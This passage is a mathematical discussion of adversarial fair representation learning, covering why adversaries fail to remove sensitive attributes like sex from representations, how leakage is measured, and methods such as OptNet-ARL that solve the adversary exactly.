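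On chest X-rays, gradient adversaries hid very little demographic information. Parikh and colleagues tried Ganin and Lempitsky's method and a variant that aligns men and women separately within each diagnosis. Attackers recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.98 when the network was trained without an adversary. Attackers could recover demographic information across eight adversary strengths and five random seeds.

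*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) also reports that stronger censoring did not help, and that adversarial training lowered accuracy on both the main task and the sensitive attribute. It describes "de-censoring", in which the attacker learns to transform the censored representations into a form that makes the attribute easier to predict.

Deka and Sutherland (2023) report the most extreme result in *MMD-B-Fair*. They trained neural-network classifiers on representations from several methods, using the Adult data, criminal records from Florida and health-insurance claims. The classifiers recovered the sensitive attribute s with 100% accuracy from LAFTR representations, even when LAFTR's fairness term was heavily weighted. They did the same with FCRL, which has no adversary and limits the information about s through a contrastive estimate based on telling matching pairs of examples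 from mismatched ones. The failure is therefore not limited to gradient adversaries.

Perfect recovery is surprising, since the other columns of the Adult data do not determine gender exactly. It may be possible because LAFTR's original encoder receives the sensitive attribute s as an input along with x, so it can copy gender exactly into the representation in a form that the adversary fails to detect. If Deka and Sutherland kept this design, their result shows a worse failure than one would expect from an encoder that does not receive s. They were also testing competitors to their own method, so they may have tuned the baselines less carefully.

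Cerrato and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets. Their attacker was an automated search over many kinds of models and settings. It performed well above chance at many or all fairness weights against the gradient-reversal model and other deterministic encoders, but close to chance against encoders that add randomness or round their outputs to a few values. The researchers chose each model's settings with the fairness term switched off, so the gradient-reversal model might have leaked less if it had been tuned for removal.

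They also offer a theoretical reason for the difference. If an encoder gives every input a different output, then z contains exactly as much information about s as x does:

$$I(Z;S)=I(X;S),$$

where I is mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent. Cerrato and colleagues apply this to deterministic networks with one-to-one activation functions, such as the sigmoid. But the activation function alone is not enough. A layer that gives the gender column a weight of zero produces the same output for a man and a woman whose records otherwise match. The equation also concerns what is recoverable in principle, and an actual attacker may find the information very hard to extract.

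Randomness can also make an encoder seem safer than it is. Parikh and colleagues tested a noisy encoder and found that attackers given one random representation per X-ray could predict sex with an AUC of only 0.502 to 0.536. The encoder failed the test when attackers used the average representation or several random draws for the same image. Releasing more than one random representation of the same X-ray could therefore undo the protection.

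Fair decisions are also weak evidence that information has been removed. On the insurance data, Deka and Sutherland used FCRL representations to predict five medical conditions, and the rates of positive predictions differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between age groups. But those predictions were rather inaccurate, and a classifier that makes the same prediction for nearly everyone is fair by this measure whatever the representation contains.

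### Why accuracy at the majority rate does not show removal

Deka and Sutherland consider an attacker's accuracy ideal when it equals the share of the largest group. Their representations met this standard, which was 50% on the Adult test set, 66% on the criminal records and 76% on the insurance claims. An attacker that learns nothing will score at this rate by always choosing the largest group, but an attacker can also score at this rate when the representation reveals a good deal about the group.

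Suppose 32.5% of the people in a dataset are women, and the representation is a single bit z that is 1 for half of the people and 0 for the other half. Women make up 45% of the people with z = 1 and 20% of those with z = 0, so the bit is informative about gender. But men are the majority in both groups, so an attacker is most accurate when it guesses "man" for everyone. That guess is right 67.5% of the time, the same as without z. An attacker that guesses "woman" when z = 1 and "man" when z = 0 is right only 62.5% of the time.

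The second attacker is more revealing, as its results for each group show:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all people | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| Share of the group with z = 1 | 69.2% | 40.7% |
| Share the second attacker gets right | 69.2% | 59.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the last row, about 64%. An attacker with no information would get 50%.

Balanced accuracy also measures how differently a yes-or-no rule treats two groups. If an employer interviews only people with z = 0, 59.3% of men get an interview but only 30.8% of women. The gap of 28.5 percentage points equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 100%, and the same relation holds for any yes-or-no rule, though the sign may be reversed. Chouldechova and Roth point to earlier theory that uses this relation to bound a decision rule's disparate impact, the harm it does to one group relative to another.

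### What the other measures can miss

Reporting balanced accuracy does not help if the attacker was trained for ordinary accuracy. In the example, an attacker that always guesses "man" gets every man right and every woman wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The evaluator must also give the two groups equal weight in training, or lower the threshold for guessing "woman".

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold because it depends only on how the attacker ranks people. For the one-bit representation, it is again about 0.64, counting ties as half. But AUC still varies with the attacker. In the earlier example with men at 0 and women at −1 or +1, ranking by z gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, while ranking by z² gives 1.

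Both measures are averages, so they can also hide a severe leak that affects few people. If the representation reveals group membership with certainty for 1% of each group and reveals nothing about anyone else, balanced accuracy is 50.5% and AUC is about 0.51.

A two-sample test compares the distribution of representations for women with the distribution for men and doesn't need to classify any individual. Deka and Sutherland use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let U and U′ be the representations of two random women, and V and V′ those of two random men. With a kernel k that measures similarity,

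$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(U,U')]+\mathbb{E}[k(V,V')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(U,V)].$$

The result is positive if people resemble members of their own group more than members of the other group. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is about 0.064 for the one-bit representation with a bandwidth of 1.

Two-sample tests can find leakage that accuracy misses, because many small differences add up across a sample. In the one-bit example, a simple comparison of 64 women with 64 men would detect the difference about 90% of the time at the 5% significance level, even though no attacker can do better than always guessing the majority. Deka and Sutherland tested their representations in batches of 64, using a kernel trained to find differences, and concluded that two-sample tests are far more sensitive to leakage than classification accuracy.

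The choice of kernel can still hide a leak. A Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth barely distinguishes nearby points, so larger variations in z can mask an attribute stored in tiny differences. Deka and Sutherland therefore train against several bandwidths at once. Statistical significance is also a poor measure of a leak's size, since a large enough sample makes even a trivial leak significant.

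A permutation test estimates what score to expect by chance. The evaluator shuffles the values of s among the records, which breaks any link with z, then retrains the attacker and measures its score. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance scores. If the attacker scores at least as well on 12 of 1,000 shuffles as it does on the real labels, the p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. The mouse study used shuffled labels to set its chance level, which helps when an attribute has many categories of unequal size.

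Shuffling the labels does not improve a weak attacker, and it can give the wrong baseline when records come in clusters. For instance, if a dataset has hundreds of tweets per author, recognizing an author helps the attacker a great deal with the real labels, but not after the labels are shuffled tweet by tweet. The evaluator would need to shuffle the labels between authors, keeping each author's tweets together.

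Finally, all these measures can miss leakage to someone who knows more than z. Parikh and colleagues used a non-adversarial method to hide gender in a version of the Adult data with half the high-earning women removed. The best attacker had an AUC of 0.58 overall, but 0.85 among people in the same income class. An attacker who knows whether a person earns more than $50,000 could therefore learn much more about that person's gender than you would expect from the overall AUC.

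### What a successful or failed attack proves

If an attacker predicts s from z better than a correctly calculated chance level on new records, z and s are dependent, regardless of how the designer trained the encoder or how badly the training adversary did.

A failed attack is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the attacker is subject to the same three errors as the training adversary. In one test by Parikh and colleagues, linear attackers were close to chance on representations from which nonlinear attackers recovered sex with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.91. To guard against sampling error, they required the upper confidence limit on the AUC to be at most 0.55. Some of their models for detecting an enlarged heart failed this requirement even though the best attacker's AUC on the predicted risks was only about 0.515.

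A confidence limit covers only the attackers that the evaluator tried. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute "guarded" when nobody can train a classifier to predict it better than chance. Establishing that requires a bound that holds for every possible attacker, so a list of failed classifiers is not enough.

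## How can the adversary be solved to its optimum at each training step?

Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had a suitable architecture for recovering race from the tweets, but training left it with poor weights. A designer can rule out this kind of failure by recomputing the adversary's best weights whenever the encoder changes. Nobody knows how to do this exactly for a deep network, but a single formula gives the best weights for ridge regression, and a short, reliable optimization finds them for logistic regression.

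### The best linear adversary

A linear adversary predicts s as w·z + b. Ridge regression picks the w and b that minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i-w\cdot z_i-b\big)^2+\rho\,\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where ρ is the size of the penalty on large weights. The best b makes the average prediction equal the average of s, so we can subtract the averages from s and z and forget about b. Let C be the covariance matrix of z, and let c list the covariance of each coordinate of z with s. Multiplying out the square turns the objective into

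$$\mathrm{Var}(s)-2\,w\cdot c+w^{\top}(C+\rho I)\,w .$$

Its gradient is zero when (C + ρI)w = c, which gives the best weights and the lowest loss:

$$w^{*}=(C+\rho I)^{-1}c,\qquad J_s=\mathrm{Var}(s)-c^{\top}(C+\rho I)^{-1}c .$$

If no coordinate of z has any covariance with s, then c is zero, and the adversary does no better than a constant guess.

Suppose z is a single number with variance 1, gender s is coded as −1 or +1 in equal groups, so that it also has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Without a penalty, the best weight is 0.6 and the loss is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. With a penalty of ρ = 0.5, the best weight falls to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, and the mean squared error rises to 1 − 2(0.4)(0.6) + 0.4² = 0.68. The penalty term adds 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, so the minimum of the full ridge objective is 0.76. The designer could give the encoder either 0.68 or 0.76 as the adversary's loss, and the two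 have different gradients.

### Kernel ridge regression in OptNet-ARL

Sadeghi and colleagues extended this to kernels with OptNet-ARL, a method that solves for the adversary and the target predictor from scratch at every training step.

Let K̃ be the n × n matrix of similarities k(z_i, z_j) between the training examples, after subtracting row and column averages, and let s̃ be the list of sensitive attributes minus their average. With coefficients a, the adversary's predictions on the training examples are K̃a, again relative to the average. It minimizes

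$$\frac1n\lVert\tilde s-\tilde K a\rVert^2+\rho\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

We can treat the penalty as n extra training examples whose correct answer is always 0. Stacking them under the real ones gives

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}\tilde K\\ \sqrt{n\rho}\,I\end{bmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{bmatrix}\tilde s\\ 0\end{bmatrix},$$

and the objective becomes ‖u − Ma‖²/n, which is ordinary least squares. The vectors Ma that the adversary can produce form a flat space, and the closest one to u is the foot of the perpendicular from u to that space. By Pythagoras's theorem,

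$$J_s=\frac1n\Big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert P_M u\rVert^2\Big),\qquad P_M=M(M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}.$$

The length of u depends only on the labels, so the encoder can affect the loss only through the projection P_M. The same formula holds for income, with its own matrix and labels. Putting both into the weighted objective (1−λ)J_y − λJ_s and dropping the constants, the encoder minimizes

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_{M_s}u_s\rVert^2-(1-\lambda)\,\lVert P_{M_y}u_y\rVert^2 .$$

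The paper's equation 11 gives this objective with λ and 1 − λ swapped. As printed, λ = 0 means hiding gender no matter what other information is lost, whereas in equation 3 it means ignoring gender. Trying every λ from 0 to 1 produces the same set of encoders under either version, but a single value copied from the paper might not produce the same encoder.

OptNet-ARL also differs from textbook kernel ridge regression by penalizing ‖a‖² instead of aᵀK̃a, the squared norm of the fitted function. The vector s̃ can be split into components along the eigenvectors of K̃, which are patterns across the training examples. OptNet-ARL's adversary reproduces a share κ²/(κ² + nρ) of the component with eigenvalue κ, and the textbook version reproduces κ/(κ + nρ). The experiments used ρ = 0.0001, so nρ is 0.01 for a batch of 100. At κ = 0.1, the shares are then 50% and 91%. Small eigenvalues usually belong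 to fine-grained patterns, so at the same ρ this adversary is worse than a textbook one at finding gender in small details of z.

### How the encoder learns from the solution

The encoder needs to know how J_s changes with each of its weights θ. OptNet-ARL takes the answer from a result that Golub and Pereyra published in 1973:

$$\frac12\,\frac{\partial\lVert P_M u\rVert^2}{\partial\theta}=u^{\top}(I-P_M)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial\theta}\,M^{\dagger}u .$$

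M†, the pseudoinverse of M, gives the least-squares solution, so M†u is simply the list of the adversary's best coefficients, a*. And (I − P_M)u is what remains of u after the fit. Its upper half is the list of the adversary's errors on the real examples, r = s̃ − K̃a*. The lower half of M never changes. The gradient therefore simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial J_s}{\partial\theta}=-\frac2n\sum_{i,j} r_i\,a^{*}_j\,\frac{\partial k(z_i,z_j)}{\partial\theta}.$$

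(The subtraction of averages drops out because r and a* each sum to zero.)

Typically r and a* are both positive for women and both negative for men. With a Gaussian kernel, moving a woman's representation closer to a man's or away from another woman's then raises the adversary's loss. The effect is weak for pairs already far apart compared with the bandwidth, since their similarity is near zero and barely changes.

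### The envelope theorem

The best coefficients a* change whenever the encoder does, yet the gradient above contains no derivative of a*. This is an instance of the envelope theorem. Let f(w, θ) be the adversary's objective and w*(θ) its best weights. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}f\big(w^{*}(\theta),\theta\big)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw^{*}}{d\theta}.$$

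At the minimum, ∂f/∂w is zero, so the last term vanishes no matter how strongly w* changes with the encoder. The computer can therefore solve for w*, treat it as a constant, and differentiate f with respect to the encoder.

We can check this on the one-dimensional example. Let the encoder multiply z by t, so that its variance is t² and its covariance with gender is 0.6t. The ridge objective is then

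$$f(w,t)=1-1.2\,tw+t^2w^2+0.5\,w^2 .$$

Holding w at 0.4 and differentiating with respect to t at t = 1 gives −0.48 + 0.32 = −0.16. A longer method substitutes the best weight first to get 1 − 0.36t²/(t² + 0.5), whose derivative at t = 1 is also −0.16.

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares several envelope theorems, which have different conditions. One version requires f to be strongly convex in w, meaning it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. A ridge penalty guarantees this for linear, kernel and logistic adversaries. If several sets of weights are equally good, the minimum value may have a kink, and Danskin's original theorem then gives only a slope for each direction of change.

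The set of permitted weights must also stay the same when the encoder changes. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives a counterexample in which the permitted values of y depend on x: one player maximizes −y² + y + 2x + 2 over y, subject to y + x ≥ 0. At x = −1 the constraint binds, and the derivative of the maximum with respect to x is 3, whereas holding y fixed gives 2. A kernel adversary has the same problem if the designer replaces the penalty with a constraint on the function's norm, aᵀK̃a ≤ 1, because K̃ depends on the encoder.

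This is why gradient reversal gives the right gradient once the adversary's weights are optimal, provided the encoder's penalty is exactly the objective the adversary minimizes. An adversary trained by gradient descent, with enough extra steps between encoder updates, would give the encoder the same gradient as the closed-form solution.

An adversary that stops slightly short of its optimum gives a slightly wrong gradient. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) proves that if the weights are treated as constants, the error is at most proportional to their distance from the optimum. Including an estimate of how the weights respond makes the error shrink with the square of that distance. Suppose the adversary above stops at w = 0.39 instead of 0.40. Treating the weight as a constant gives a gradient of −0.1638, and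 including the response gives −0.1602, compared with the true value of −0.16. The derivative through the solution is therefore unnecessary at the exact optimum but can reduce the error when the adversary stops just short of it.

### A new adversary for every batch

The number of operations needed to solve for a* grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the 45,222 records of the Adult data, it is about 9 × 10¹³ per training step, before constant factors. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore fit the adversary to one batch at a time, which takes about a million operations for a batch of 100.

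The adversary is then optimal only for that batch. It is also fitted and scored on the same few examples, so it finds patterns that exist by chance. Suppose z has 50 coordinates and no relation to gender. A linear adversary without a penalty will still explain 50/99, or about half, of the variance of gender in a batch of 100. With a single coordinate, it would explain about 1%. In both cases, the encoder is trained to remove information about gender that z doesn't contain.

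The chance patterns differ between batches, but their effect on the gradient doesn't fully average out. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) showed that when an image generator is trained against a discriminator, learning the discriminator from a sample biases the generator's gradient. *Dr. FERMI* (2023), which penalizes unfair predictions rather than leaky representations, reports that computing its penalty separately for each batch also biases the gradient, so training fails to converge and may even produce an unfair model.

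*Dr. FERMI* makes the batch gradient unbiased by introducing extra variables that turn the penalty into an average over individual examples. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) takes a similar approach and guarantees an approximate solution at any batch size, even one. But training in *Dr. FERMI* has to maximize over some of the extra variables by gradient steps, so they can lag behind the model, as an adversary trained by gradient steps does. The designer must therefore choose between an up-to-date solution with a biased gradient and an unbiased gradient from a solution that can be out of date.

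OptNet-ARL accepts the bias. In a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs and representations, batch size made little difference above 25, though such a small representation gives a batch few chance patterns to offer. OptNet-ARL tends to use small representations anyway. If the adversary and target predictor are linear and z can take any values, the best number of coordinates is the number of negative eigenvalues of

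$$\lambda\,\tilde S^{\top}\tilde S-(1-\lambda)\,\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y,$$

where S̃ and Ỹ hold the sensitive attributes and the targets minus their averages. A single yes-or-no target such as income can contribute at most one negative eigenvalue, so one coordinate is enough. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that nonlinear predictors need no more than this, since they can do more with each coordinate.

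Another option is to fit the inner regression on some examples and score it on others. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, split their data in this way. Their inner regression runs in the opposite direction to an adversary, predicting a model's output from the sensitive attribute. The penalty is the variance of those predictions, which is zero when the average output is the same for every value of the attribute. The inner regression is a neural network, so its best weights may not be unique, and a method that relies on them could be unstable. They work instead with the best function h, and obtain the gradient

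$$2\,\mathbb E\big[(h(s)-\mu)\,\partial_\theta f_\theta(x)\big],$$

where f is the model's output and μ its average. One can also derive this from the envelope theorem, because the variance of h(s) equals the total variance of f minus the minimized squared error of the inner regression. With a finite sample, the gradient is only as good as the fit of h.

### What exact solving promises

Theorem 2 of Sadeghi and colleagues supports using exact adversaries. It compares encoders by J_s and J_y, the losses of the best possible adversary and the best possible target predictor. One encoder dominates another if its J_s is higher and its J_y is lower, meaning that it hides gender better and predicts income better. The theorem states that an encoder trained with exact solutions "cannot be dominated" by one trained with approximate solutions, whatever λ each used.

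The theorem follows because the exact method minimizes (1−λ)J_y − λJ_s over all encoders. An encoder that dominated the result would have a lower value of this objective, which contradicts the minimum. The proof doesn't depend on how the other encoder was obtained, so the theorem would also hold for an encoder with random weights.

The theorem's guarantee is also very weak. Suppose exact training gives a gender loss of 0.20 and an income loss of 0.12, while approximate training gives 0.23 and 0.13. The approximately trained encoder then hides gender better and predicts income slightly worse, which is consistent with the theorem. There is no guarantee that exact training does at least as well as any other method on both measures.

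More seriously, the theorem assumes that training finds the best of all possible encoders. OptNet-ARL solves only the adversary and the target predictor exactly. It trains the encoder by stochastic gradient descent, which, according to the paper, reaches only local optima. If exact training got stuck at 0.18 and 0.14, the approximate encoder above would dominate it. The comparison also uses the losses of the training adversary's own class, so it implies nothing about a later attacker of another type.

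### When the penalty is not the adversary's own loss

The envelope theorem no longer applies if the encoder's penalty P differs from the objective f that the adversary minimizes. The best weights make ∂f/∂w zero but not ∂P/∂w, so the chain-rule term for the weights' dependence on the encoder remains. Ablin and colleagues point out that treating the weights as constants then gives the wrong gradient, even when the adversary is at its exact optimum.

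This can happen by accident. In the one-dimensional example, a designer might use the ridge weights but give the encoder the mean squared error, 0.68, without the penalty term. Holding w at 0.4 as t changes still gives a slope of −0.16. This has the right sign, but the true slope is about −0.107 because the adversary's weight would fall a little as z grows.

With an entropy penalty, treating the weights as constants can be much more misleading. Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy objective rewards the encoder when the adversary's predictions are uncertain. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression without a ridge penalty, fitted to its optimum. If its weights stay fixed, shrinking z moves every prediction towards ½ and raises the entropy, so the gradient pushes the encoder to shrink z. But refitting the adversary would enlarge its weights by the same factor, leaving its predictions and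 their entropy unchanged.

Ferber, Gupta and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimal Adversaries for Learning Fair Representations*, deal with this by implicit differentiation. There is no formula for the best weights of a logistic regression, but there is an equation that they must satisfy. For two groups and a penalty of (ρ/2)‖w‖² on the weights, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(\hat s_i-s_i)\,z_i+\rho\,w=0,$$

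where ŝ_i is the predicted probability that person i is a woman. If z_i changes by a small amount dz_i, the weights must change by some dw that keeps the equation true. Working out both effects gives

$$D\,dw=-\frac1n\Big[(\hat s_i-s_i)\,dz_i+\hat s_i(1-\hat s_i)\,z_i\,(w\cdot dz_i)\Big],$$

$$D=\rho I+\frac1n\sum_j\hat s_j(1-\hat s_j)\,z_jz_j^{\top}.$$

The computer doesn't have to solve this for every record. It solves Dx = ∂P/∂w once, and then adds to the ordinary gradient for each z_i the correction

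$$-\frac1n\Big[(\hat s_i-s_i)\,x+\hat s_i(1-\hat s_i)\,(z_i\cdot x)\,w\Big].$$

The method never stores the adversary's training history, so it makes no difference how the computer found the best weights.

Ferber and colleagues use two penalties, the entropy of the predictions and the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy. They criticize alternating methods for treating the adversary's weights as constants. That criticism is fair for entropy. For cross-entropy, the encoder's penalty differs from the adversary's objective only because it omits the ridge term. They add that term once to a sum over all examples, so with 40,000 records it has little influence unless z is very small, and the correction is tiny too. Any large gain over alternating training in the cross-entropy case would then come from fitting the adversary fully and not from the extra derivative. (Anyone implementing the method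 should derive the equations afresh. The printed adversary loss lacks a logarithm, and the printed equation for the change in W lacks the ridge term's contribution.)

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) also note that, by the envelope theorem, implicit derivatives add nothing when the encoder maximizes the adversary's own loss. Instead of that loss, they use a penalty they call purely heuristic, the squared length of the adversary's best weights, ‖w*‖². They reason that a linear classifier gives a large weight to any coordinate useful for recognizing the concept, and that all weights should be zero if the representation contains nothing about it.

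Their method fits linear adversaries to several layers of a network at once, and some of those layers have up to 800,000 outputs. The matrix D would then have 640 billion entries. But a batch of m examples supplies only m vectors for the sum in D, so an identity known as the Woodbury formula reduces the problem to an m × m system. With the representations as the rows of H, and Σ a diagonal matrix of the values ŝ(1 − ŝ),

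$$D^{-1}w=\frac{w}{\rho}-\frac{1}{\rho^2m}\,H^{\top}\Big(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac{1}{\rho m}HH^{\top}\Big)^{-1}Hw .$$

(The version in the paper omits the 1/m inside the large brackets.)

The adversary in *Deep Concept Removal* is only approximately optimal. Between encoder updates, it takes a fixed number of gradient steps from its previous weights (5, 10 or 20 in one set of experiments). Small batches can make training unstable, which Klochkov and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of D. Taking more steps or increasing ρ helps, but extra steps slow training and a larger ρ may leave the adversary too weak to fit the concept.

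### Turning the maximization into a minimization

Usman and colleagues avoid both the inner solution and its derivative by rewriting the logistic adversary's problem. Code gender as g = +1 or −1, and let σ be the function that squashes a score into a probability. The adversary maximizes

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(g_i(w\cdot z_i+b)\big)-\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

the log-likelihood of the correct answers minus a ridge penalty. The encoder wants this maximum to be as low as possible.

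The rewriting starts from an identity for a single example with score m:

$$\log\sigma(m)=\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\big[\alpha m+\alpha\log\alpha+(1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha)\big].$$

The minimum is at α = σ(−m), which is the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong answer. With one such α_i for each person, the objective is only quadratic in w, and its best value has a formula:

$$w^{*}=\frac1\rho\sum_i\alpha_i g_i z_i .$$

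The best b requires the α values of the women and of the men to have the same total. Substituting w* leaves

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i g_i z_i\Big\rVert^2+\sum_i\big[\alpha_i\log\alpha_i+(1-\alpha_i)\log(1-\alpha_i)\big].$$

This is the dual of the adversary's problem. Its minimum over α equals the adversary's maximum over w and b, so the encoder and α can be updated together to minimize the same function. The circling seen in the xy game cannot occur, because small enough descent steps always lower a smooth function.

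The dual also reverses the direction of the optimisation error. An ordinary adversary that isn't fully trained underestimates how much information the representation leaks. In the dual, any α values that meet the constraints give an upper limit on how well the adversary could do, so values that aren't yet optimal overestimate the leakage, which is the safer error. The limit applies only to this penalized class of adversaries on the training data. It also requires the two groups' α values to have equal totals. Usman and colleagues only encourage this with a penalty, so the limit may not hold early in training.

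The squared length in the dual has a familiar form. If the two groups each have m members and every α_i is ½, it becomes

$$\frac{m^2}{8\rho}\,\Big\lVert\bar z_{\text{women}}-\bar z_{\text{men}}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Replacing the dot products between representations with a kernel turns the squared distance between averages into an estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the two-sample measure that Deka and Sutherland used. An α of ½ everywhere means that the adversary assigns everyone equal probabilities of being a woman or a man, which also happens when ρ is very large. When α is not ½ everywhere, the dual is a reweighted discrepancy. People whom the adversary classifies with confidence get an α near 0, and those near its decision boundary get a larger one. The encoder therefore mainly brings together the women and men who are already hardest to tell apart.

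The method needs one α for every training example and compares examples in pairs, so the computation for a full step grows with the square of the number of examples. In practice, each step updates only the α values for the examples in its batch. The exact dual applies to linear and kernel logistic adversaries, but not to neural networks.

### Why the scale of the representation matters

An encoder can raise a ridge adversary's loss without removing any information. In the one-dimensional example, dividing z by ten reduces the variance to 0.01 and the covariance to 0.06. To make the same predictions as before, the adversary would need a weight ten times as large, which would increase the penalty.

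| | Original z | z divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge adversary's weight, ρ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.118 |
| Its mean squared error | 0.68 | 0.986 |
| The same with the penalty term | 0.76 | 0.993 |
| Mean squared error of an unpenalized attacker | 0.64 | 0.64 |

After the encoder divides z by ten, the ridge adversary's loss is close to 1, the loss of a constant guess. A later attacker without a penalty can multiply its weight by ten and predict as well as before. Dividing z by ten has the same effect on the adversary as multiplying the penalty ρ by 100, so if ρ is smaller, the encoder can get the same result by shrinking z further.

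In OptNet-ARL the target predictor also has a ridge penalty, so shrinking z makes income harder to predict too. This weakens the encoder's incentive to shrink z when λ is small, but much less so when λ is close to 1. If the target predictor is a neural network without a penalty, shrinking z may make income almost no harder to predict.

The encoder can also lower the penalty in *Deep Concept Removal* by scaling z up. If it multiplies z by ten, the best ridge weight in the example falls from 0.4 to about 0.06, because small weights now suffice. The squared length of the weights drops by 98%, although gender is as easy to predict as before. Klochkov and colleagues therefore put a batch normalization layer on top of the representation, which gives every coordinate a standard spread within each batch.

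OptNet-ARL scales every representation to length 1 and sets the kernel's bandwidth to 1. Two points can then be at most 2 apart, so similarities range from 0.135 to 1, and the encoder can no longer shrink everything towards zero. It could still crowd all the representations into a small patch of the sphere, where every similarity is close to 1 and the adversary again needs large coefficients. (In one dimension, length 1 would leave only the values −1 and +1, with no useful gradient, so the one-dimensional experiments presumably used some other scaling.)

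Standardizing each coordinate separately can also leave information that the ridge adversary misses. Let q have variance 1 and be independent of gender, and let the representation be (q, q + 0.01s). Both coordinates have a variance of almost exactly 1. An attacker can recover gender perfectly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second and multiplying by 100. The ridge adversary with ρ = 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.9998, because it penalizes the large weights needed to use such a small difference.

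Whitening closes this gap for linear adversaries. It transforms z so that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated, which makes C the identity matrix. The ridge objective's minimum is then

$$J_s=\mathrm{Var}(s)-\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{1+\rho},$$

while an unpenalized linear attacker's loss is Var(s) − ‖c‖². Both depend on the encoder only through ‖c‖², so the encoder can raise the adversary's loss only by making the linear attacker's predictions worse.

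## When does the whole game have an exact solution?

OptNet-ARL solves for the adversary and the target predictor exactly but still trains the encoder by gradient descent, which can stop short of the best encoder. Sadeghi and colleagues (2019) show that if the encoder is linear too, a single eigenvector calculation finds the best one.

### One matrix for the whole game

Suppose x is white, that is, already whitened and with mean 0. Let c_s list the covariance of each coordinate with gender, and c_y the covariance of each with income. A linear encoder outputs coordinates of the form z_j = g_j·x. Linear predictors without a penalty can undo any stretching or mixing of these coordinates, so we can assume that the directions g_j have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The lowest possible losses are then

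$$J_s=\mathrm{Var}(s)-\sum_j (g_j\cdot c_s)^2,\qquad J_y=\mathrm{Var}(y)-\sum_j (g_j\cdot c_y)^2 .$$

Each sum is an explained variance, the amount by which the best linear prediction improves on a constant guess. In the weighted objective (1−λ)J_y − λJ_s, the variances are constants, and the rest is

$$\sum_j g_j^{\top}B\,g_j,\qquad B=\lambda\,c_sc_s^{\top}-(1-\lambda)\,c_yc_y^{\top}.$$

The encoder should make this sum as low as possible. An eigenvector of B is a direction v for which Bv = βv, and including it adds its eigenvalue β to the objective. A negative β means the direction helps the target predictor more than the adversary, after weighting. The best encoder therefore uses every eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue and no others. If the designer limits z to r coordinates, the best encoder uses the eigenvectors with the r most negative eigenvalues.

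This is also why a single yes-or-no target needs only one coordinate. Any direction g perpendicular to c_y adds λ(g·c_s)², which is never negative. On the Adult data, the method compresses 14 attributes into one number. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 20 broad categories, it uses 19 coordinates when λ is small and one when λ is large.

Directions with an eigenvalue of zero don't change the objective, but Sadeghi and colleagues leave them out because they might contain sensitive information. For example, the earlier coordinate with men at 0 and women at −1 or +1 has no covariance with gender. If it has none with income either, its eigenvalue is zero, but including it would reveal gender to anyone who squares it.

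If x is not white, we whiten it first. With C_x for its covariance matrix, this gives

$$B=C_x^{-1/2}\big(\lambda\,c_sc_s^{\top}-(1-\lambda)\,c_yc_y^{\top}\big)C_x^{-1/2}.$$

The cost of the eigenvector calculation grows with the cube of the number of inputs, which is trivial for 14 attributes.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let x be white with two coordinates, and let c_s = (0.6, 0) and c_y = (0.4, 0.4). Only the first coordinate is correlated with gender, while both are equally correlated with income. At λ = 0.5,

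$$B=0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.16&0.16\\0.16&0.16\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.10&-0.08\\-0.08&-0.08\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about 0.130 and −0.110, so z has one coordinate. Its direction is about (0.355, 0.935), which gives

$$z=0.355\,x_1+0.935\,x_2 .$$

The explained variance of gender is (0.6 × 0.355)², or about 0.045, and that of income is about 0.266. The objective is half the first minus half the second, or −0.110, which equals the eigenvalue. Adding the other eigenvector would raise the explained variance of gender to 0.36 and that of income to 0.32, which would raise the objective to 0.02.

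| λ | Direction | Explained variance of gender | Explained variance of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.180 | 0.320 |
| 0.2 | (0.604, 0.797) | 0.131 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | (0.355, 0.935) | 0.045 | 0.266 |
| 0.8 | (0.109, 0.994) | 0.004 | 0.195 |
| Near 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.160 |

The first reductions in leakage remove little information about income. Moving λ from near 0 to 0.2 removes more than a quarter of the explained variance of gender but less than 2% of that of income. The last reductions remove much more of the explained variance of income.

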